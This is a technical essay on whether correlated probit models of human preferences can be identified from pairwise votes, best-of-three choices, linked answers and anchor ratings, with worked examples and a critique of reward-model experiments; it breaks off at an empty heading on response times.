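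Pairwise votes can still carry some information about covariance under the theorem. When the means differ, each win rate constrains the spread of one difference. In simulations with different means and random covariances, the correlated model fitted to pairs was right 68% of the time and the logistic model 63%. With equal means and random covariances, the correlated model was right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Real data presumably lie in between, and the win rates alone are not enough to determine which fitted correlations come from the data and which from the starting values.

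### The order of the means, but not the distances

The probit formula divides the gap between two means by a positive standard deviation, so A wins more than half the votes against B exactly when A's mean is higher. Pairwise comparisons therefore identify the order of the means, whatever the covariance matrix is.

This relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution. In the Pell Grant example, the majority prefers the option with the lower mean, so a normal model would put the two means in the wrong order.

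Pairwise data can sometimes rule out the normal model. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no order of the means is consistent with the votes. A stricter test uses the fact that the standard deviation of A − C cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations of A − B and B − C. If most judges prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C must be at least the smaller of those two shares. Shares of 60% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 55% for A over C fail this test, so no correlated probit model can produce them, although a mixture of groups with different rankings can.

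The distances between the means are not identifiable. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single vote gives only the direction of a preference. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices don't show which preference is stronger. Win rates measure the gap between two means only relative to the noise in that comparison, so a tiny edit to a response can win 98% of votes against the original. *ResponseRank* infers strength from other data, such as how quickly each judge answers, since faster answers often go with stronger preferences.

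The distances between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that loses 10 half the time and wins some amount the other half. The agent should take the gamble if the win is worth 11, which makes the average reward 0.5, but refuse it if the win is worth 9, which makes the average −0.5. In both cases, preferences without noise rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

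Noisy votes would settle the matter if we knew the covariance matrix up to scale, but not if we have to estimate it from the same votes. Here are two models of the three outcomes:

| Comparison | Win rate | Model with a win of 11: gap / standard deviation | Model with a win of 9: gap / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe over loss | 84% | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Win over safe | 86% | 11 / 10 | 9 / 8.2 |
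| Win over loss | 98% | 21 / 10 | 19 / 9.0 |

Both sets of standard deviations are possible, because with three options the only requirement is that none exceeds the sum of the other two. The models give the same win rates, but the gamble is worth taking only under the first. An analyst who used Case V would find that the first model fits perfectly and would take the gamble. That decision would depend on the assumption of equal, independent noise, and the perfect fit would not be evidence for that assumption.

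### The sign of a correlation is a convention

A mood that raises a judge's opinion of every option equally doesn't affect the judge's choices, but it affects the correlations between the options' utilities. Suppose three options have utilities with unit variances, and every pair has a correlation of −0.2. Adding the same independent random term, with variance 0.5, to all three utilities raises each variance to 1.5 and each covariance from −0.2 to 0.3, so each correlation becomes 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. The choices haven't changed, so they are equally compatible with a negative correlation and a positive one.

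Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández give a general formula for models in which every variance is 1. For any positive number c, one can replace each correlation ρ with

cρ + (1 − c)

and multiply the means by √c, provided that the new correlation matrix is admissible. If the comparisons also have noise of their own, its variance has to be multiplied by c as well. With c = 1.5, a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is the mood example in reverse. Admissible means that no combination of the utilities has a negative variance. Three correlations of −0.2 pass this test. With c = 2 they would all be −0.6, and the sum of the three utilities would have a variance of 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, which is impossible.

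Values of c below 1 always give an admissible matrix, because they amount to adding a shared term and rescaling. A large enough shared term makes every correlation positive, so any set of choices can be described without negative correlations, but not always without positive ones. In the Netflix model, the correlation of −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* becomes positive if c is below 0.69.

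The choice of c can change the conclusions of a real study. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández analysed data from 96 female students who were shown pairs drawn from six well-known women, three former US first ladies and three athletes, and chose which of the two they would rather talk to for an hour. In the first solution, the correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton was −0.37. They expected a stronger negative relation, so they raised c to 1.10, the largest admissible value, and the correlation became −0.51. The correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and the athlete Jackie Joyner-Kersee went from 0.04 to −0.05.

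The change also affected which correlations were statistically significant. In the first solution, preferences for the speed skater Bonnie Blair correlated positively and significantly with those for every other woman except Clinton, but in the second, none of Blair's correlations was significant. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and this ambiguity remained even though the researchers had each student's answers to all 15 pairs. The authors compare the choice of c to the choice of a rotation in factor analysis, where researchers may pick whichever of several equivalent solutions best suits their theory. This is a reasonable way to describe the data, but the −0.51 is then not evidence for the theory that led them to choose it.

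Other normalisations also introduce correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues make each row of the covariance matrix sum to zero. If the utilities are independent with equal variances, this makes every correlation −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three options and −0.11 for ten. These negative correlations come only from subtracting each judge's average, so they are not evidence that people who like one option tend to dislike the others.

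If the noise can be correlated, the variance of a single option's utility is also a matter of convention. For part of their proof, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues subtract the first option's utility from every option's utility. The first option then has zero variance, and its noise becomes part of the others' utilities. All the choices stay the same, so comparisons can't show that judges disagree more about one option than about another in any absolute sense.

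These changes can only multiply the variances of utility differences by a common factor, because shared terms cancel when one utility is subtracted from another. The ratios of these variances therefore don't depend on the normalisation. In the three-option example above, the ratio of the variance of the difference between options 2 and 3 to that between options 1 and 2 is 1 when the correlation is 0, and 0.2 when the correlation is 0.8. Pairwise votes cannot determine this ratio here because options 2 and 3 have equal means. Three-way choices can, because lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.2 raises option 1's share from 63.4% to 70.5%.

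## Collecting best-of-three choices

In a best-of-three choice, a judge sees three options and picks a favourite. A pairwise win rate depends only on the mean and spread of the difference between two utilities. In a three-way choice, the favourite has to beat both rivals, so its share of the choices also depends on the correlation between two such differences. That correlation depends on the covariances of the options' utilities.

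Counting the unknowns suggests that pairwise votes and best-of-three choices together are enough to identify the model. With three options, the correlated probit model has nine parameters, and normalisation removes five, leaving four unknowns. The pairwise votes give three win rates, which is one too few. The best-of-three shares add two more numbers, because they sum to one, bringing the total to five. The shares alone would be too few, so a study of three options needs pairwise votes as well. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise and best-of-three probabilities together determine the whole normalised model for any number of options.

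### From choices to rankings

The proof first converts choices into rankings. Suppose a judge prefers j to k, and then also sees i. Either i becomes the favourite, and the judge's ranking is i, j, k, or j is the favourite of all three. Therefore

P(ranking i, j, k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the favourite of three).

In the three-option example from the previous section, option 1 has mean 1, options 2 and 3 have mean 0, all variances are 1, and the only nonzero correlation is 0.8, between options 2 and 3. Option 2 beats option 3 in 50.0% of pairwise votes and wins 14.8% of three-way choices. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of judges with the ranking 1, 2, 3, which is 35.2%. Similar subtractions give the shares for the other five rankings.

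| Rankings | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 | 35.2% each |
| 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 | 9.2% each |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 5.6% each |

The subtraction is valid only if the third option leaves the utilities of the other two unchanged. Thurstone's contrast effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, would break this assumption. The violation is sometimes detectable, because the subtraction gives a ranking a negative probability when an option wins a larger share of three-way choices than of pairwise votes against one of the same rivals. No random utility model allows this, so it is worth checking for before fitting one.

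### Six slices of a plane

Choices depend only on differences, so we can subtract the average of the three utilities from each of them without losing anything. The results sum to zero, and two coordinates are enough to describe them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use

V₁ = (X₁ + X₂ − 2X₃) / √6 and V₂ = (X₁ − X₂) / √2,

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the utilities. V₁ measures how far options 1 and 2 are jointly ahead of option 3, and V₂ measures the lead of option 1 over option 2. Each judgement is now a point in a plane. Together the judgements form a normal cloud, which is usually elongated and not centred on the origin.

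Options 1 and 2 tie along one line through the origin, options 2 and 3 along another, and options 1 and 3 along a third. The lines are 60° apart and cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues list the slices in order around the origin as 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2, 3-2-1, 2-3-1 and 2-1-3, so crossing a line always swaps two neighbours in the ranking. The probability of a ranking is the fraction of the cloud in its slice. The remaining step is to show that these six fractions determine the position and shape of the cloud.

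We can stretch the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Straight lines stay straight and still meet at one point, and every judgement stays in its slice, so the six probabilities don't change. The stretch does change the angles between the lines, so we now know the shape of the cloud but no longer know those angles. We only have to locate the lines relative to the centre of the cloud.

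### Distances, angles and a triangle

The pairwise win rates give each line's distance from the centre. A round cloud has a standard normal distribution along any direction, so the fraction of it on one side of a line depends only on that distance. If option 1 beats option 2 with probability p, the distance is Φ⁻¹(p), which is negative when p is below one half. In the example, a win rate of 76.0% puts the 1–2 line and the 1–3 line at a distance of 0.71. Options 2 and 3 have a 50% win rate against each other, so their line passes through the centre.

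The joint probabilities determine the angles. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that if two lines stay at fixed distances from the centre, the fraction of the cloud beyond both lines always falls as the angle between them grows. Exactly one angle therefore matches the observed probability, and its cosine is the correlation between the two utility differences. In the example, option 1 would win 63.4% of three-way choices if the angle were 60° (a correlation of 0.5). It wins 70.5%, so the angle must be 25.8° and the correlation 0.9.

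The angles then determine the relative amounts of noise. Option 1's lead over option 3 equals its lead over option 2 plus option 2's lead over option 3. We can draw each lead as an arrow at right angles to its line, with a length equal to the lead's standard deviation. Because the leads add up, the arrows form a triangle, whose angles determine the ratios of its sides. Here the angles are 25.8°, 77.1° and 77.1°, so the short side is 0.447 times as long as the others. Squaring this gives 0.2, the ratio of variances that pairwise votes could not determine. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the same argument but solve for the sides with two linear equations.

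Multiplying each distance by the matching standard deviation gives the gap between two means. If the standard deviation of the 1–2 difference is √2, the gap is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Three-way choices therefore identify the relative distances between means as well as the correlations, and only the overall scale is set by convention. The 1–2 and 2–3 gaps must also sum to the 1–3 gap, which uses the fifth of the five numbers. If the sum is off by more than sampling error, the normal model is wrong. This check has no power when all the means are equal, because the gaps are then all zero.

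### Joining the triples

With more than three options, each triple has its own arbitrary scale. Two triples that share a pair can be put on a common scale, because the variance of the difference between the two shared options must be the same in both.

For example, suppose the triple of options 1, 2 and 3 gives variances of 2 for the 1–2 difference, 2 for 1–3 and 0.4 for 2–3, while the triple 1, 2 and 4 gives 1 for 1–2, 3 for 1–4 and 2 for 2–4. Doubling the second triple's variances makes the two values for 1–2 agree and gives 6 for 1–4 and 4 for 2–4. The triple 1, 3 and 4 then gives the variance for 3–4 in the same way. The triples that contain option 1 are enough to link every pair, which for ten options means 36 of the 120 possible triples.

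Once we know the variance v(i, j) of every difference, the normalisation gives the covariance matrix. The rows of the matrix sum to zero and the variances sum to n, so adding up v(i, j) over all j gives n·Var(i) + n. This determines each variance, and

Cov(i, j) = (Var(i) + Var(j) − v(i, j)) / 2.

The gaps between means, together with the rule that the means sum to zero, determine the means. This completes the identifiability proof.

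The normalised matrix can look wrong to someone who knows how the data arose, even though it predicts the same choices as the original matrix. In the three-option example, it has a variance of 1.73 for option 1 and 0.64 for each of the others. Normalisation lowers the correlation between options 2 and 3 from 0.8 to 0.36, and changes option 1's correlation with each of them from zero to −0.82. Anyone comparing correlations from two studies should first check that the studies used the same normalisation and the same set of options.

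### Three equally good options

When the means are equal, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. All three lines pass through the centre of the round cloud, so the fraction of the cloud in any wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. If r is the correlation between an option's two utility differences, its share of the choices is

share = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π.

The formula for the car's share in the bus example was a special case. Under the probit model, an option that is only as good as its two rivals never wins more than half of three-way choices, so one that does must be better than both.

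Now let all the variances be 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between options 1 and 2 and none between option 3 and the others. Option 3 corresponds to the car, so r = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and its share is 42.8%. For option 1, the difference from option 2 has variance 0.4 and the difference from option 3 has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so r = 0.2/√0.8 = 0.224 and options 1 and 2 each have a share of 28.6%. Independent noise with equal variances would give each option a third. Every pairwise vote splits evenly under both the correlated and the independent noise.

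To recover ρ, the correlation between options 1 and 2, we work backwards through the formula from 42.8%. Subtracting 0.25 and multiplying by 2π gives 1.12, and taking the sine gives r = 0.90. Since r = (1 + ρ)/2, ρ = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80.

This inversion assumes that the means are equal, the variances are equal, and option 3 is uncorrelated with the others. The even pairwise votes support equal means, but nothing in the data supports the other two assumptions. If instead all three utilities are uncorrelated, but option 3 has a standard deviation of 3 and the others have standard deviations of 1, then r is 9/10 for option 3 and the shares are again 42.8%, 28.6% and 28.6%. The first description has two near-duplicates and the second has one divisive option, but they are the same model under different normalisations. In both, the variance of the difference between options 1 and 2 is 0.2 times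 the variance of the difference between either one and option 3. The choices identify this ratio.

### The most-chosen option can have a lower mean

If the means of options 1 and 2 rise from 0 to 0.1 and everything else in this example stays the same, each of them beats option 3 in 52.8% of pairwise votes. But in three-way choices they win only 30% each, while option 3 wins 40%. Options 1 and 2 tend to do well with the same judges, so they split those judges' votes, and option 3 gets most of the rest.

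A logistic model fitted to these three-way choices gives option 3 a reward log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 above the others. This estimate reverses the order of the means, and more data would only make the wrong answer more precise. Xu and colleagues obtained the same shares and the same error from a population with two opposed groups, but here the correlation produces them without any groups. Options 1 and 2 need a lead of about 0.35 over option 3 to match its share of three-way choices, and with that lead each beats it in nearly 60% of pairwise votes.

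A team that starts collecting three-way choices therefore also has to change its noise model. In this example, a logistic model gets the order right from pairwise votes but not from three-way votes, while a correlated probit gets it right from either. An existing training pipeline could easily end up using a logistic model with three-way votes, because the logistic formula is convenient to extend to larger sets.

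### What holds without normal noise

These reversals require some options to be more correlated, or more variable, than others. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, examines when choice shares reveal the order of the fixed parts of the utilities, without assuming a particular noise distribution. The key condition is that the noise is exchangeable, meaning its joint distribution stays the same if options swap noise terms. Normal noise with mean zero is exchangeable when every option has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation.

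If the noise is exchangeable and judges pick the option with the highest noisy utility, they choose a better option at least as often as a worse one. If the noise can also take any value, they choose the better option strictly more often. Charles Manski proved this for independent noise in 1975, and later work extended it to exchangeable noise. A logistic model fitted to three-way choices would then rank the options correctly, even if it got the differences in utility wrong. Strong correlation alone therefore doesn't change the ranking, provided it is the same for every pair.

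Without exchangeability, the noise can be lopsided. With two options, this only changes the vote share above which option 1 is the better option. If option 1's noise exceeds option 2's 60% of the time, that threshold is 60%. With three options, Komarova shows that no single rule converts vote shares into a ranking for every noise distribution, because opposite rankings can produce identical shares.

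A ranking becomes recoverable again if the noise has a fixed distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale common to all the options. Each set of shares then corresponds to only one set of differences between the options, but this correspondence depends on the distribution. Komarova plots the shares at which two options tie under three normal distributions with different correlations, and obtains three different curves. An analyst who has only the shares from one set of three options would therefore need to know the correlations to tell which option is better. The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues avoids this requirement by adding pairwise votes and assuming normality, but it does not cover noise of an arbitrary shape.

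### How many answers it takes

Identifiability concerns what can be learned from unlimited data. For finite data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that, with high probability, estimates every mean and covariance for n options to within ε. The number of answers it needs grows as n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of options or halving the error requires about four times as many answers. The algorithm uses at most n(n − 2) different triples. For 100 options, that is at most 9,800 of the 161,700 possible triples.

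The result is stated in terms of full rankings of three options, not best-of-three picks. A ranking contains the judge's favourite and all three pairwise preferences, so it carries more information than a pick. Since picks and pairwise votes together determine the same six ranking probabilities, a study that uses them should need a number of answers of the same order, but with a larger constant.

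They also prove that no method that fixes its questions in advance can have a much better dependence on n or ε. The proof uses two models with equal means whose covariance matrices differ essentially only in the covariance of one pair of options. Only answers to questions that include both options can help distinguish the models, and each such answer carries little information, at most ε² on a standard measure. If the pair appears in at most log(1/δ)/(4ε²) answers, the estimate is off by at least ε/4 with probability at least δ under at least one of the models.

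With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a study needs more than 460 answers for every pair to have a 99% chance of keeping every error below 0.0125. Ten options form 45 pairs and each triple covers three of them, so the minimum total is about 6,900 answers. For 100 options, it is about 760,000.

The upper bound also depends on γ, the smallest probability of any ranking of any three options. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because if an option always loses, the choices reveal almost nothing about its covariance with the others. But the bound is proportional to γ⁻²⁴. Since there are six rankings, γ is at most 1/6, and even then this factor is 4.7 × 10¹⁸. Halving γ multiplies the bound by about 17 million.

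This number is too large to use in planning a study, because the proof takes the worst possible error at each step, from probabilities to angles to lengths to covariances, and multiplies the results. The lower bound doesn't contain γ, so the true dependence on γ remains unknown. In the example with equal means and a correlation of 0.8, γ is 0.072 and γ⁻²⁴ is about 3 × 10²⁷. Yet if the other parameters are known, 1,000 three-way choices are enough to estimate option 3's share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and the correlation with a standard error of 0.09. The theorem is informative about how the number of choices needed grows with the number of options and the desired accuracy, but it is nearly useless for estimating that number.

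Rare rankings are still a problem. The previous section described two models of a gamble, one with a win worth 11 and one with a win worth 9, that predict the same pairwise votes but opposite decisions. Three-way choices can distinguish them, because judges would pick the loss as their favourite 1.1% of the time under the first model and 1.4% under the second. But it would take about 6,000 answers to separate those figures by two standard errors, even if the pairwise win rates were known exactly. Triples of options close in quality are much more informative about correlation, so it makes sense to collect some pairwise votes first and use them to choose the triples.

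### The cost of asking

A judge who reads three responses instead of two has about 50% more to read. A pairwise vote carries at most 1 bit of information, a best-of-three pick at most 1.58 bits, and a full ranking of three at most 2.58 bits, which is 0.50, 0.53 and 0.86 bits per response read. If reading takes up most of a judge's time, a pick is therefore barely more efficient than a pairwise vote, and a full ranking is more efficient than either. A full ranking also removes the need for separate pairwise votes. These figures leave out the main advantage of three-way questions, which is that the answers provide information about correlation.

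The total reading time can still be long. At one minute per response, the minimum of 6,900 answers for ten options takes 345 hours, and the minimum for 100 options takes about 38,000 hours. This is feasible for a short, fixed list such as a menu or a set of policies, but not for a chatbot that writes new responses to every prompt, unless the model computes covariances from features that many responses share. If all that matters is which of two responses most people prefer, the extra reading is unnecessary.

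Judges may also skip some of the reading when they have three long responses to compare. Suppose the options are equally good and have independent noise of equal size, but option 3 always appears first and 14.2% of judges pick the first response without looking at the others. Option 3 then wins 42.8% of the choices and the others win 28.6% each, as they would if the noise on options 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.8. Showing the options in random order removes this false correlation, but the careless answers still pull all the shares towards one third, so a true correlation of 0.8 would look like 0.72.

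Komarova analyses this problem by assuming that each judge considers only some of the options and picks the best of those. Suppose the noise is exchangeable, what judges consider doesn't depend on the options' utilities, and some judges consider all three options. The analyst can then recover the ranking of options 1 and 2 if judges are as likely to consider only options 1 and 3 as only options 2 and 3. This requires comparing each option's share with the share it would get if all the options were equally good, rather than comparing the raw shares. If the two probabilities differ, the same shares can again come from opposite rankings. Showing the options in random order helps balance these probabilities when judges skip options because of their position, but not when they skip the longest one.

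## Linking a judge's answers and adding absolute ratings

Researchers can learn about correlated noise without three-way questions by recording which pairwise answers came from the same judge. They can also ask judges whether a single response is good enough, which gives information about the level of the utilities that comparisons can't provide. Response times are easier to collect than either of these, but they add less information.

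### Two answers from one judge

Suppose judges like options 1, 2 and 3 equally on average, so every pair splits 50–50. If different judges answer "1 or 2?" and "1 or 3?", their answers are independent, and both choose option 1 25% of the time. If one judge answers both, the answers tend to agree because both depend on that judge's utility for option 1. With uncorrelated utilities of equal variance, 33.3% of judges choose option 1 both times. If options 2 and 3 are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.8, the judge is answering almost the same question twice, and the figure rises to 42.8%.

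These are also option 1's shares in a best-of-three choice, because a judge who prefers option 1 to each of the others would pick it from all three. So as long as a judge's utilities stay the same between answers, linked comparisons contain all the information that three-way choices do, and the identifiability proof in the previous section applies to them too.

The calculation works for any two linked answers. As in the proof for three-way choices, the two win rates and the joint frequency determine the correlation between the two utility differences, which psychometricians call the tetrachoric correlation. Writing v(i, j) for the variance of the difference between options i and j, it equals

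r = (v(1,2) + v(1,3) − v(2,3)) / (2√(v(1,2) v(1,3))).

In the near-duplicate example, the variances are 2, 2 and 0.4, so r is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Two comparisons that share no option, such as 1 against 2 and 3 against 4, are informative in the same way, because their correlation also depends on the covariances.

### Judges who contradict themselves

If a judge's utilities stay fixed, the judge's answers form a ranking. With three options there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. With six options there are 32,768 patterns and only 720 rankings. Real judges sometimes answer in cycles. Thurstone's model gives such answers a probability of zero, so even one judge who answers in a cycle rules it out.

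In 1987 the psychometrician Yoshio Takane proposed adding an independent normal error, e(i, j), to each comparison. In the resulting Thurstone–Takane model, a judge prefers i to j if U(i) − U(j) + e(i, j) is positive. The error represents anything that affects only that comparison, such as a misclick or a detail that stands out only when those two options are side by side.

The error also weakens the link between answers. If every comparison in the near-duplicate example has an error variance of 0.5, the correlation between the differences underlying the first two answers falls from 1.8/2 = 0.90 to 1.8/2.5 = 0.72. The share of judges who choose option 1 both times falls from 42.8% to 37.8%. An analyst who left out the error would conclude that options 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.8. Cyclic answers would reveal the mistake, because about 8% of judges would give them and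 a model without the error predicts none.

Linking each judge's answers provides many more statistics than anonymous votes do. In their study of 96 students and six well-known women, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández had 15 win rates and 105 correlations between pairs of answers, or 120 statistics. The full model has 42 parameters: 6 means, 21 variances and covariances, and 15 error variances. Citing Tsai's *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (2003), they state that a model of n options needs n + 2 constraints, as many as the normalisation in the earlier sections imposes. With six options, 8 constraints leave 34 unknowns, well below the 120 statistics.

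Three options give only six statistics, but the model has seven unknowns if each pair has its own error variance, so an analyst has to assume that the error variances are equal. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández made this assumption in their final model even with six options, and estimated the error variance at about a quarter of the variance of one utility.

The method depends on how much of a judge's opinion persists between answers. If half the variance of each utility were redrawn at every answer, the correlation of 0.9 in the near-duplicate example would fall to 0.45 and the joint frequency to 32.4%, about what uncorrelated options produce. With enough options, the pair-specific errors can account for this redrawn noise, and the fitted covariance matrix then describes lasting tastes. A best-of-three choice also reflects passing moods that affect two similar options alike. Lasting tastes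 matter for predicting a person's answers next week, while the total correlation matters for predicting today's choice from a menu.

Two linked answers per judge are enough in principle, since the calculation uses only single answers and pairs of answers, but the questions have to overlap in some way. MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, identifies its 227 annotators, but it has only about two responses per prompt (10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts). Annotators therefore rarely compare one response with two others, and their linked answers mainly reveal tastes for features that many responses share. Storing annotators' identities is still worthwhile, if only because treating one person's answers as independent overstates the evidence.

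### What researchers knew before 2025

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues write that identifiability results for the correlated probit model "did not exist" before their 2025 paper. Taken literally, this is wrong, and their appendix cites earlier work on the problem.

Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, studied data in which each person chooses once from the full set of options, such as car, train or bus for the journey to work. With J options, the analyst has to fix J + 2 parameters by convention, the same number that Tsai's work implies for linked comparisons. Albright, Lerman and Manski had stated the number of free parameters earlier, in 1977.

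Bunch also showed that a normalisation with the right number of constraints can still leave the parameters unidentified. In one faulty normalisation, options 1 and 2 have variance 1 and an unknown covariance, while option 3 is independent with an unknown variance. This allows both of the previous section's descriptions of the same choices, the one with two near-duplicates and the one with a divisive option. This normalisation appeared in a 1979 book by Carlos Daganzo and in a 1982 simulation study before Dansie pointed out the problem in 1985. Bunch tests for such mistakes by checking whether the free parameters can be recovered from the covariance matrix of the utility differences.

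Psychologists had results for richer data. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped covariance matrices that are equivalent for ranking data into classes, and fully characterised the classes for Cases III and V. The 2003 paper examined the same question for judges who each compare every pair. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández then gave constraints that produce a readable correlation matrix, and a formula for moving between equivalent solutions. By 2007, researchers had worked out which parameters are set by convention for full-menu choices, complete rankings and linked comparisons.

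The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form that treats the covariance matrix of the utility differences as observable. Bunch does this and asks which normalisations are compatible with that matrix. This leaves open whether the choice probabilities determine the matrix. The count in the previous section showed that the shares from one fixed menu of three options don't determine it, so explanatory variables that differ between people, such as travel time, have to provide the remaining information.

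Cherapanamjeri and colleagues answer this question for partial menus, meaning pairs and triples from a longer list, with no explanatory variables and no record of who gave which answer. This result and their bounds on the number of answers required are new relative to the earlier work. They also prove that anonymous answers about pairs are never enough, whereas Thurstone had only noted that there were more unknowns than equations. Their work overlaps most with earlier work when there are only three options, because a three-way ranking is then a complete ranking. The step of their proof from a joint probability to an angle also uses the same fact as the tetrachoric correlation, which psychometric software already relied on.

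### Two quality thresholds

Linked comparisons still concern only differences, so to measure the level of the utilities, someone has to judge the options one at a time. Anchor labels do this by recording whether a single option is above a fixed quality threshold. Fang and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ below τ₂. If a response's utility is normal with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability that it passes threshold k is

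q(k) = Φ((r − τₖ)/s).

Let z(k) = Φ⁻¹(q(k)), which turns the probability back into a number of standard deviations. Then r − τ₁ = s·z(1) and r − τ₂ = s·z(2). Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates r and gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z(1) − z(2)) and r = τ₁ + s·z(1).

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities of 84.1% and 50%. The z values are 1 and 0, so s = 2/1 = 2 and r = −1 + 2 = 1. With 100 judges, the standard errors are about 0.3 for s and 0.25 for r.

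A single threshold would fix the level but not the scale, because doubling every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold would leave all the labels and pairwise win rates the same. Two thresholds also fix the scale, but Fang and colleagues point out that thresholds too close together give almost the same label twice, and that a threshold gives little information if nearly all responses pass it or nearly all fail it.

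The numbers −1 and 1 are arbitrary, but the thresholds can have a meaning. If they stand for "acceptable" and "excellent", half the judges in the example consider the response excellent. But the judges then have to agree on what "excellent" means, and some may be more generous or strict than others, a problem that comparisons avoid. If both thresholds shift together from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the utilities, the formula gives a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24 instead of 2.

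### Anchors from other models

Fang and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It learns from the share of votes each response received and from whether each response fell below both thresholds, between them or above both. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest model, with about a billion parameters, on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better response higher.

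| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Normal, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The normal model without anchors does worse than Bradley–Terry on three of the four datasets, so a variance output is not useful by itself. Anchors improve it in 11 of 12 cases, most on MultiPref, where it was below chance without them. The gains can be small for larger models. With 8 billion parameters and HelpSteer2, accuracy is 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the best anchored version of the small model beats the unanchored one by at most 2.2 percentage points.

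Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from models, not people. They used scores from either Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, or two DeepSeek language models that graded each response on six criteria. They placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores, so a response that passes the upper threshold is in the top quarter of the training responses according to another model, which is not an absolute standard.

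This makes the accuracy gains hard to interpret. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so a network trained on its labels may improve simply by imitating a better model. The experiments don't include the natural control, a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra scores. Imitation is probably not the whole explanation, because on HelpSteer3 a 3-billion-parameter network with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8%, above Flash's own 81.7%. But the same network reached 79.4% with the Bradley–Terry loss and no anchors, so it may have combined the preference data with Flash's anchors without any help from better identification.

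The labels also violate the identifiability proof's assumption that each label comes from one random draw of the utility, so that a divisive response passes a threshold with some judges and fails with others. The Skywork model gives each response one score, so its labels never vary. Every pass probability is 0 or 1, and the formula for s no longer gives a positive standard deviation. The s that the network learns from such labels therefore mainly reflects how hard the score is to predict, not how much people disagree.

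A simulation provides better evidence for the theory. Fang and colleagues drew a utility for each response, derived the labels from it and trained on 10,000 examples. The anchored network recovered the means and standard deviations, and it still outperformed the unanchored one after they randomly changed 40% of the labels. Random changes are a mild test, though, because a language model that consistently overrates long answers would repeat the same error thousands of times. The formulas should work with labels from several people per response, but the experiments on real data don't test that.

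### From anchors to a covariance

Fang and colleagues assume uncorrelated noise. Their formulas have a further consequence, which they don't draw: combined with pairwise votes, anchors also determine the covariance of two options whose means differ. The anchors give the means and standard deviations of A and B. If A wins a share p of the votes and z = Φ⁻¹(p), the correlated probit formula says that the standard deviation of the difference is (r(A) − r(B))/z. Squaring this and solving for the covariance gives

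cov(A, B) = ½ [ s(A)² + s(B)² − (r(A) − r(B))²/z² ].

Suppose A has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, while B has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If A wins 67.3% of the votes, z is 0.447 and the covariance is zero. If A wins 71.8%, z is 0.577, the covariance is 1 and the correlation is 0.5. When the means are equal, the gap and z are both zero, so the formula is undefined. The estimate is also imprecise when the means are close. With 1,000 votes and perfectly known means and standard deviations, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.11 in this example, but it rises to about 0.5 if the gap between the means is 0.2 instead of 1.

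With anchors, the sign of this covariance is no longer just a convention, because a mood that raises every utility now changes the labels. But a lower threshold changes the labels in the same way. If the thresholds vary between judges with variance 1, independently of the utilities, both estimated variances rise by 1. The pairwise votes stay the same, so the estimated covariance also rises by 1. A positive covariance may then mean only that some judges are stricter than others. If each judge labels both responses, the joint frequency of the labels gives the covariance even when the means are equal, but varying thresholds raise this estimate too.

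### Response time as a sign of strength

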